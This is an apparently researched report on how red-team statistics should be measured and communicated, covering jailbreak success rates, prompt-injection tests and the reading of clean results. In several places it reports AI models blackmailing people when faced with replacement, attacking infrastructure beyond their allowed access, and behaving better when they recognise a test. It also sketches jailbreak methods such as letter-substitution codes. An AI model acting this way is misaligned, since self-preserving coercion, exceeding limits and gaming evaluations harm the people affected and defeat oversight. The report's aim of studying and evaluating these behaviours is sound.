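Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 3% of failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts there are about 10 real successes, and the judge recognises nine of them. It also counts about 30 of the 990 failures as successes. The red team therefore reports 39 successes, or 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. More attempts would narrow the confidence interval around 3.9% but would not correct the judge's error.

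The same judge can overstate low rates and understate high ones. With the error rates Timm and colleagues found for their automated checks, a true rate of 1% would appear as 3% and a true rate of 50% as 39%, so the gap between a strong model and a weak one would look smaller than it is.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This recovers the true 1% in the example, but only if the red team knows the judge's error rates precisely. If the FPR were 2% instead of 3%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of about 2%. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the judge by hand on each new attack or defence, for example on 100 responses. That is enough to reveal a very inaccurate judge, but if a reviewer finds three false positives among 100 failed attempts, the 95% interval for the FPR runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, which is far too wide to correct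 a rate near 1%.

Comparing rates is harder still, because a judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks and miscounts 16% of failed ones as successes, giving a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% and miscounts 30%, giving 60%. The second model looks much less safe, but the difference is due entirely to the judge's errors.

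Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges to more than five million responses, and for some attacks the success rates differed by up to 25%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed a ranking. A jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when responses were judged by a set of fixed rules, but the rates were 64% and 36% when ChatGPT was the judge. A report that compares models should therefore give the judge's error rates for each model separately.

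### Best setting, average setting, every setting

Many jailbreaks have settings of their own, and the choice of settings can matter more than the choice of jailbreak. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested "bijection learning", which teaches a model a code that replaces some letters with others and then sends the harmful request in that code. The attacker chooses how many letters to replace and how many examples of the code to show. The researchers tried 36 combinations on 100 goals against three small open models:

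| Model | Best setting | Average of all settings | At least one of the 36 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

For Mistral-7B, a paper could truthfully report a success rate of 81%, 16% or 100%. The rate for the best setting measures what an attacker who already knows that setting can achieve with one attempt per goal. The last column measures what an attacker willing to try every setting can achieve. It matters most to a defender, who might otherwise block only the best setting and remain vulnerable to attacks that use the others.

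The average is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the researchers included. Fifteen of the 36 settings never worked on Mistral-7B, and leaving them out would raise the average from 16% to 27%. Maple and colleagues use the gap between the best and average settings to measure how typical a published rate is, but an author can change that gap by adding or removing settings that never work. Publishing the rate for every setting, as they recommend, avoids this problem.

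The 100% figure also allows 36 attempts per goal, while the 81% allows one. Repeating the best setting 36 times would show how much of the increase comes from varying the setting and how much from extra attempts. By the paper's definition, the best setting leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the 81% may show how weak Mistral-7B's safeguards are rather than how well the code works.

### DeepSeek R1: 50 out of 50

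In January 2025, Cisco reported a 100% attack success rate against DeepSeek's R1 model. Cisco's researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each. The program found a jailbreak for every request.

Cisco's rate is a share of goals, and its post does not give the number of tries per goal. R1 may therefore have refused most of the prompts and still scored 100%. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* nevertheless said that the chatbot "took the bait on all 50 attempts". Both the article and the post could lead readers to believe that R1 never refuses.

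The test supports some comparisons, provided that the program made a similar effort against each model. SecurityWeek gives the rate for OpenAI's o1 as 26%, or 13 goals out of 50. The gap between o1 and R1 is very unlikely to come from the choice of goals, so a small test is enough to compare them. But Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 96%, according to Futurism, only two goals fewer than R1. Fifty goals are too few to show that R1 is worse than Llama, although the headlines singled out R1.

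Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened the model's safety. The test compared finished models that differed in many ways, so it can't identify the cause. One reader commented on the post that DeepSeek had probably just put little effort into safeguards. Cisco, which sells AI security products, used the results to recommend third-party guardrails.

An attack success rate can depend heavily on the attack used. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, a later DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, blocked 100% of harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Reporting only the first figure would give readers false reassurance.

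### Blackmail in 96% of runs

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of how models behave when they work on their own inside a fictional company. In one scenario, a model faced replacement and had access to emails that revealed an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

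The 96% rate estimates the chance that the model resorts to blackmail in one scripted scenario, without anyone trying to jailbreak it. The risk in real use is roughly that chance multiplied by how often a deployed model meets a similar situation, which the test did not measure. The think tank LawAI nevertheless cites the 96% to support a warning about what increasingly capable AI systems will do "by default", though it adds that the models had reason to think ethical alternatives would fail.

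David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called the AI blackmail study irresponsible in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get the model to blackmail someone, and that their setup left it no other logical choice. He added that a year later, nobody had seen this behaviour outside tests.

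The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, agrees about the revisions. In a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Lynch describes trying hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, then being shocked that the same prompts worked on every other leading model. The other models' rates are better evidence than Claude's, because the researchers kept the prompts that worked on Claude, which almost guaranteed it a high rate, and had not tuned them to the others. The other models' rates are a good answer to the charge that the researchers merely found a quirk of one model, but they don't address the objection that the scenario left the models little alternative to blackmail.

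*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the study on different grounds, arguing that such tests are meant to show that a behaviour exists and what triggers it, not how common it is. On this reading, the 96% shows that the behaviour is repeatable in that scenario. To estimate how likely blackmail is in practice, the author proposes measuring how long people take to provoke it, much as security testers measure how much effort a jailbreak takes.

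Lynch's follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), is more explicit about these limits. It states that the researchers searched deliberately for failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. A low rate may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario that triggers the behaviour in that model.

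A low rate can also result from training on scenarios similar to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations unlike the training scenarios. A buyer who saw only the blackmail rate would probably have thought Sonnet 4.5 was as trustworthy as those models.

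### What would settle the dispute

If a rate describes the model as well as the test, it should help predict the results of other tests. To test this, several red teams could each write their own goals and attack the same models, using an agreed number of attempts and a judge whose errors they had measured on every model. If the models came out in nearly the same order each time, a buyer would have good reason to trust a ranking from one test. Conley and Chang's results suggest that the order is unlikely to stay the same between single-prompt attacks and conversations, but it could still stay the same within each type of attack.

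Developers can run a more direct check, because they can see how people use their models. Before release, a developer would predict how often the model will give harmful answers in ordinary use. After release, it would have people review a random sample of real conversations and compare the rate of harmful answers with the prediction. For very rare failures, the sample would have to be large or concentrate on high-risk topics.

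Reports of behaviour that researchers provoke on purpose omit how many scenarios they tried without success. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected their animals' most impressive signs without checking how often such signs would occur by chance. Funding collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee and its trainers and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. A red team could produce a similarly complete record by giving new testers a fixed amount of time and publishing every scenario they try, with the result of each run.

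## What "no vulnerabilities found" shows

When a red team makes hundreds of attempts and none succeeds, its report may give a success rate of 0%, or simply "no vulnerabilities found". A test can easily produce no successes when the true rate is 1%, so a release board can't tell from either wording how much risk remains. Statisticians calculate the highest true rate that could plausibly produce this result. Security testers treat an unsuccessful search as a lower bound on the effort needed to find a flaw, and care more about whether the team would have found one if it existed. A later section covers experiments on how to word a negative result.

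### The rule of three

As in the forecasts of repeated attempts, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p will all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean result becomes. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

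p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that surgeons still needed reminding of it. Keyhole surgery was booming, and some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died or even had complications. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 cases, since the approximation is poor for fewer. After ten clean attempts, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

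The exact interval from the section on the statistical view has a slightly higher upper limit, about 3.7/n, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

### Zero in 129 browser scenarios

In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether instructions hidden in web pages could hijack Claude Opus 5 while it used a browser. The test had 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded when Anthropic turned on "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards, which checks incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Applying the rule of three to the 129 scenarios gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3/129, or about 2.3%.

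The limit should be calculated with n as the 129 scenarios. Using all 1,290 attempts would make it ten times lower, but the results without safeguards show that attempts in the same scenario shouldn't be counted separately. With extended thinking on, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, or about 48, all in 11 scenarios where attempts worked roughly 43% of the time. This is Model B's pattern, so repeating an attack in one scenario adds little information about the others. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success, so readers can choose the right count. Anthropic also ran the test without extended thinking and again had no failures in auto mode, but those runs used the same 129 scenarios and don't raise n to 258.

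The 2.3% limit applies to similar scenarios in which an attacker gets ten attempts. If a company's assistants faced 1,000 such scenarios, attackers could still succeed in up to 23. More attempts could also change the result, since an attack that works 0.5% of the time has a 95% chance of failing ten times in a row but only a 37% chance of failing 200 times in a row. Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. With the checks on incoming material turned on, but not the full auto mode, attackers succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 coding scenarios and 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios.

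The news outlet The Decoder covered the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and explained in the article that the rate was zero only with auto mode on. But "solved" is much too strong for a result that is compatible with a 2.3% failure rate. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had one successful attack in the same test with auto mode on, which gives an upper limit of 3.6%. The two results are nearly the same evidence, but only the zero result could have led to that headline.

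In this system card, Anthropic repeats its earlier warning about relying on fixed sets of known attacks. It calls the browser test adaptive but does not say whether the attackers practised against auto mode itself. Anthropic was still setting up a bounty programme in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

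### Would the test have found a flaw?

A clean result means little if the attacks were too weak to break anything. Anthropic also ran its test scenarios without safeguards, which provides a useful check on this. Attackers broke Claude Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. The attacks were clearly strong enough to work on an unprotected model, so auto mode accounts for much of the difference.

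The evidence from Opus 5 alone is weaker. Opus 5 resisted most attacks without help, so auto mode had a known weakness to cover in only 11 scenarios. Zero failures in 11 gives an upper limit of 24% on the failure rate, compared with 4% for zero in 71. The Mythos result is therefore the better starting point for judging how well auto mode works.

The chance that a test finds a flaw that exists is called its power. Suppose a release board thinks a new model is 80% likely to have a universal jailbreak, and its red team would find one 60% of the time. Out of 100 such models, 80 would have a universal jailbreak. The team would find it in 48 of them and miss it in 32. The other 20 models would have nothing to find. That makes 52 clean results, of which 32 would be wrong, so a clean result lowers the probability of a jailbreak from 80% to about 62%. In general, by Bayes' rule:

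probability after a clean result = prior × (1 − power) / ( prior × (1 − power) + 1 − prior )

The prior is the probability before the test. Starting from 80%, the result depends heavily on the power:

| Power of the test | After one clean result | After a second, independent one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 76% |
| 60% | 62% | 39% |
| 90% | 29% | 4% |

A second team adds this much only if its chance of missing the flaw doesn't depend on whether the first team missed it. If both teams work from the same list of public jailbreaks, the second clean result adds far less.

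The board has to guess both starting numbers, but it can use past results to do so. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it had tried, so 80% may be too low for a similar model. Statisticians disagree about whether such judgements belong in a report. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that they do, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Even starting points meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After zero failures in 129 scenarios, a Bayesian who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would estimate a rate of 0.8%, while one who began with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, would estimate 0.4%.

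A cautious upper limit can also mislead in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. Suppose a bank's assistant uses ten tools, and each has passed 100 attacks without a failure. The upper limit for each tool's failure rate is 3%, and the upper limit for the sum of the ten rates is also about 3%. Adding the ten limits would suggest a 30% chance of failure in a task that exposes all ten tools, which is too high because it is very unlikely that all ten have rates near their limits and still passed every test. A red team should therefore publish the counts as well as the limit, so that readers can combine results correctly.

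### Failure types nobody has seen yet

A red team may find several weaknesses, watch the developer fix them, and then report that none remain. Ecologists have a method for judging this kind of claim. If a survey of a rainforest turns up many species only once, there are probably many more that it missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the idea to software testing, with types of program behaviour in place of species. The Good–Turing estimate is:

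chance that the next attempt reveals a new type = types seen exactly once / number of attempts

Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts and records 12 failures of six types. One type occurs five times, two types occur twice each, and three types occur once each. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new type of failure is 3/500, or 0.6%. Since three of the 12 failures were the only ones of their type, about a quarter of further failures would probably be of new types. A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, divides the square of the number of types seen once by twice the number seen twice. The result is 9/4, an estimate of about two undiscovered types. If the team reported only that it had found six weaknesses and fixed them all, the statement would be true but falsely reassuring.

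The formula has to change when no attempt succeeds, because counting only successful attempts would give an estimate of zero. Böhme therefore sorts the harmless outcomes into types as well. He ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds many semi-random inputs to other software, on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, nothing had crashed. The inputs had followed thousands of different paths through the code, 447 of which had been taken only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives about seven in a million. A first crash would count as a new type of outcome, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than this. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the same upper bound for any test that has exposed no errors. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million.

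A red team could record which safeguard stopped each attack and how far the attack got. If many of these outcomes occurred only once, the team should keep testing. The estimate of what remains undiscovered depends on how finely the team sorts its results, since broad categories leave fewer outcomes to discover.

Böhme says the estimate applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. It can also be wrong when the tester learns from earlier attempts. Ten minutes into the image-library test, his method predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements within another five minutes. The fuzzer covered 83.3%, because it had been building on inputs that reached new parts of the code, much as human red-teamers build on what works.

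### Very low rates

The rule of three also gives the number of clean tests needed to support a claim. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts takes about three million independent attempts without one. A safety system that may fail only once in 100 million hours would need 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of statistical testing could establish such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini argued much the same that year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

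A run of clean attempts is, on its own, weak evidence that later attempts will also be clean. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then see n clean attempts, the chance that the next n will all be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely better than even when n is large. A thousand clean attempts therefore give little confidence that the next thousand will all be clean, and almost none that the next million will be.

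Large tests help, but deployed models handle far more tasks than any test includes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which the company's monitor never flagged an action as part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's interests. Even if the monitor would have caught every such action, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about one in 18,000 tasks. At a million similar tasks a day, that limit would allow about 55 a day.

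Developers can try to reach lower rates by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. Anthropic relies on similar reasoning when it writes that the two layers of auto mode "fail independently". But Butler and Finelli dispute the assumption of independence for separately written programs meant to back each other up. If half of the attacks that get past one safeguard also get past the other, one attack in 200 gets through. At that rate, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successful attacks about half the time. Supporting the claim of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 scenarios with no successful attacks.

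### What the formulas leave out

All these calculations assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An adaptive attacker tries to make that assumption false. An automated attack later broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood all but one attack in thousands of hours of human testing.

A clean result also applies only to the setting tested, and a buyer who sees only that result cannot tell how the model would do in another. VentureBeat reports that a prompt-injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, at least one attempt had succeeded by the 200th in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

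Safeguards can also hide one another's failures. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several versions of the model with requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every time. But when OpenAI switched off the separate filters around an early version, the model itself rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the filters. If SecureBio had tested only the full product, it would have reported no failures and missed that the early model rarely refused on its own.

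The same problem affects tests of what a model does without an attacker. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking tasks and planted a shortcut in nearby infrastructure that the model was not supposed to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use, and a different simulation by the UK AI Security Institute supports that caution. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and still did so in 2 of 500 runs after the institute made the restriction more explicit.

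A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. If it recognises half of its tests and never misbehaves in those, 100 clean tests count as only 50, and the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate doubles from 3% to 6%. If it recognises all of them, the clean result is no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, however many tests there are. The testing group Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model either way. These percentages are probably minimums, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

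Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume future Astra models always know when they are being tested. That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. In OpenAI's coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap was about 57% after OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned a test. The tasks where a model mentioned a test therefore don't explain the improvement, though it could still be explained by models recognising tests without saying so.

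A model's recognition that it is being tested can also cause a false alarm. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Astra often identified its hacking tests as possible simulations. If it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly identified them as simulated, the 60 bad runs would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real network.

### Why failed attacks still count

Clean results have some value. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a few lines of instructions telling it not to obey emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded.

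The test covered one assistant with one secret, so it gives little information about other set-ups. But about 2,000 different people attacked that assistant, and each person was a fairly independent test of it. If one in 500 such people could have got the secret, the chance that all 2,000 would fail is under 2%. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.15% of similar attackers would succeed. The result also contradicts any prediction that an enthusiastic amateur would quickly get the secret.

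Comparisons between models are stronger evidence still, because they show that the attacks can work. On Gray Swan's benchmark, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Weak attacks can't explain Opus 5's low rate, because the same attacks succeeded far more often against a leading rival.

Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using such a model where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. These positions are compatible. When strong attacks fail, that is good evidence that similar attackers will fail too, and a company can reasonably rely on it when mistakes would be easy to reverse. If the system can move large sums of money, the company also has to consider attackers who would never enter a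 public challenge. Willison also quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", a description that fits the evidence much better than "solved".

### Measuring how much a clean result is worth

A developer could measure a red team's power by planting flaws. For example, it could weaken a model's safeguards in 20 ways without telling the testers how, then count how many of the flaws they found. If they found 12, the estimated power would be 60%, with an exact 95% interval of 36% to 81%. In the earlier example, the probability of a remaining jailbreak would then be between 43% and 72%, instead of a single figure of 62%. The planted flaws would have to be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Jailbreaks that the developer has since fixed might be the best source.

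Tests that find no vulnerabilities also need follow-up. An independent body could register each result with the number of scenarios, the attackers' skill and time, and the exact version of the system, then record whether anyone broke that version within six months. If larger tests were followed by fewer breaks, regardless of who ran them, a release board could put more trust in statisticians' limits on the failure rate. If the red team's skill predicted later breaks much better than the number of scenarios did, the board should ask about the team's skill first.

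## How decision-makers read rates, ranges and words

Testers may agree on what a 4% success rate or a clean result proves and still fail to communicate it to the people who must act on it. The statistical and forecasting views assume that a release board or a minister can use a number with a range around it. A severity grade is easier to read, and most people prefer to express uncertainty in words. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, explains that words feel more natural and that exact numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Psychologists have tested how people understand rates, ranges and words, but not severity grades, using weather forecasts, climate reports, official statistics and medical results.

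### A percentage of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens whether a 30% chance of rain means that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose that answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. Respondents in those cities most often chose "30% of the time", and most often picked the correct answer as the worst of the three.

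Most participants could restate a 30% chance of rain as "3 in 10", but they lacked the reference class, the group of cases that the percentage refers to. The reference class changes the meaning of the forecast, because someone who expects rain for 30% of the time believes that it will certainly rain.

People who had spent more of their lives with probabilistic rain forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (correlation 0.2). In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), psychologist Susan Joslyn says many people confuse the chance of rain with the area or time the rain will cover.

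How common the mistake is depends on how researchers ask about it. In a 1980 study of 79 people in Oregon, only 3% chose the answer that the forecast gave the share of the time it would rain, and 3% the share of the area. But 56% thought it gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area, when it gave the chance at any one point. The mistake had little effect on one practical decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain had to be before they would take an umbrella. The average was 56% among those who had understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to area.

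A red-team rate has even more possible reference classes than a rain forecast. "4%" could refer to attempts, goals, prompts, attackers or ordinary conversations, and which one it is can easily change a decision. Gizmodo misread Cisco's 100% rate for DeepSeek R1, which was a share of goals, as meaning that every attempt had worked.

Gigerenzer and colleagues propose that weather forecasts name the reference class and rule out likely misreadings. A red team could write: "4% of attempts succeeded (40 out of 1,000). This does not mean that only 4% of attackers would succeed, because an attacker can try again."

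Counts can make the reference class clearer. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist began telling patients instead that three to five out of every ten people taking the drug had such problems, and the patients seemed less anxious. Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies.

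This is only one doctor's impression, and the new wording both named the group and replaced a percentage with a count, so either change could have helped. A red team can easily make both changes. For Model B, it could write, "Five of the 100 prompts produced harmful answers, each in about eight out of ten attempts." For Model A, it could write that about a third of the prompts produced a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts, most of them only once. A release board would then see how the two models differ, even though both have a rate of 4%.

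### One attempt or many

*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an experiment on how people respond to the same risk over different periods. The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper. One group read the risk of a single car trip, and the other read the risk over 40,000 trips, or about 50 years of driving. The researchers calculated the second risk with the formula that also gives the chance of success over repeated attacks.

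| | Single trip | 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal accident | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1% |
| Chance of a disabling injury | 1 in 100,000 | about 33% |
| Participants who expected to change their seat-belt use | 10% | 39% |
| Participants who favoured compulsory seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The numbers may not account for the whole difference, because the single-trip group also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the other group read that they were "quite important". The researchers asked participants only what they expected to do, and did not check whether they later wore seat belts more often.

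A farming game that Slovic and colleagues ran is further evidence that people ignore small probabilities. Players could insure against five hazards, each with the same expected loss. Of the players, 73% insured against a 25% chance of a small loss, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing the farm.

A release board could dismiss a success rate of 0.01% per attempt, so the report should print the rate for one attempt next to the rate for a realistic number of attempts, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5.

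A figure for a very large number of attempts can also alarm readers unnecessarily, so the report should explain why an attacker in its threat model could make that many attempts.

Readers may also need figures for different amounts of use. Slovic and colleagues suggest that motorists and safety officials often disagree because motorists think about one trip while officials think about everyone's trips. Suppose one in 100,000 malicious emails hijacks an AI assistant. A hospital that receives 1,000 such emails a year has about a 1% annual chance of a successful attack, and may reasonably accept that risk. A regulator responsible for 10,000 similar hospitals and businesses should expect about 100 successful attacks a year.

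### What "very unlikely" means to a reader

The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, uses certain words in its reports to mean fixed ranges of probability. "Very likely" means above 90%, for example, and "unlikely" means below 33%. Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public understands the words that way. They showed eight IPCC sentences to people in 25 samples, in 17 languages, and received almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

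The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, along with its table of definitions. The other saw the numerical range in each sentence, next to the word. With the range in the sentence, the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". A glossary at the back of a red-team report is therefore a poor substitute for a number in the sentence.

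More than 60% of people gave an estimate outside the range for these two terms, even with the range in front of them. Some may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of interpreting the sentence. A release board that finds a developer's claim too confident or too cautious could likewise substitute its own opinion.

Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended, which can cause false alarm or false reassurance. They may take "An attack is very unlikely to succeed" to mean a higher risk than the testers intended, and "A determined attacker is very likely to succeed" to mean a lower one.

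Words also cover too wide a range of probabilities for many red-team results. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" could describe a failure that happens once in 20 attempts or once in a million. A million attempts would produce about 50,000 failures at the first rate and about one at the second.

Official definitions differ as well. US intelligence agencies' standard for written assessments defines "very likely" as 80% to 95%, so a national security official may read the phrase that way in a red-team report.

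Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, looked for definitions closer to ordinary usage. They derived cut-offs from how Americans in the survey said they used the four phrases, then checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers matched the new definitions, which is still less than half but more than the 26% that matched the IPCC's.

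Budescu recommends keeping the words but always printing a range next to them, and letting authors narrow the range when their evidence allows. Okan (2019) similarly advises against using words such as "slightly more likely" without numbers in health information. A red team could write "very unlikely (fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts)". When Anthropic calls severe, undetected misalignment "very unlikely" in its *Risk Report*, a reader who sees only those words could take them to mean anything from a remote possibility to a one in four chance.

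If no one can calculate a probability, the authors can still give the range they had in mind and label it as a judgement. Severity grades also need explaining. Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks includes levels named "low" and "high", which describe harm, but a hurried reader could easily take "low" to mean that an attack will probably fail. Writing "low severity, works on 90% of attempts" prevents that mistake.

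### Does a range make readers trust the number less?

A developer may worry that printing a range will make its testers look unsure of their work. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this concern with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming.

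One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The gap between 4.5 and 4.3 could be due to chance.

The researchers then combined the results of their first four experiments. The table gives the effect of adding a range or a sentence, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

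| Compared with the number alone | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

They also ran an experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website in October 2019. An article gave the British unemployment rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure more uncertain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. A red team that writes "approximately 4%" should therefore not expect the word "approximately" to make readers see the figure as uncertain.

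These results probably hold for controversial subjects too. In one experiment using migration figures and a national British sample, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but stating the uncertainty affected them much as it affected everyone else. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) refers to a growing body of research finding that openness about statistical uncertainty does not undermine credibility.

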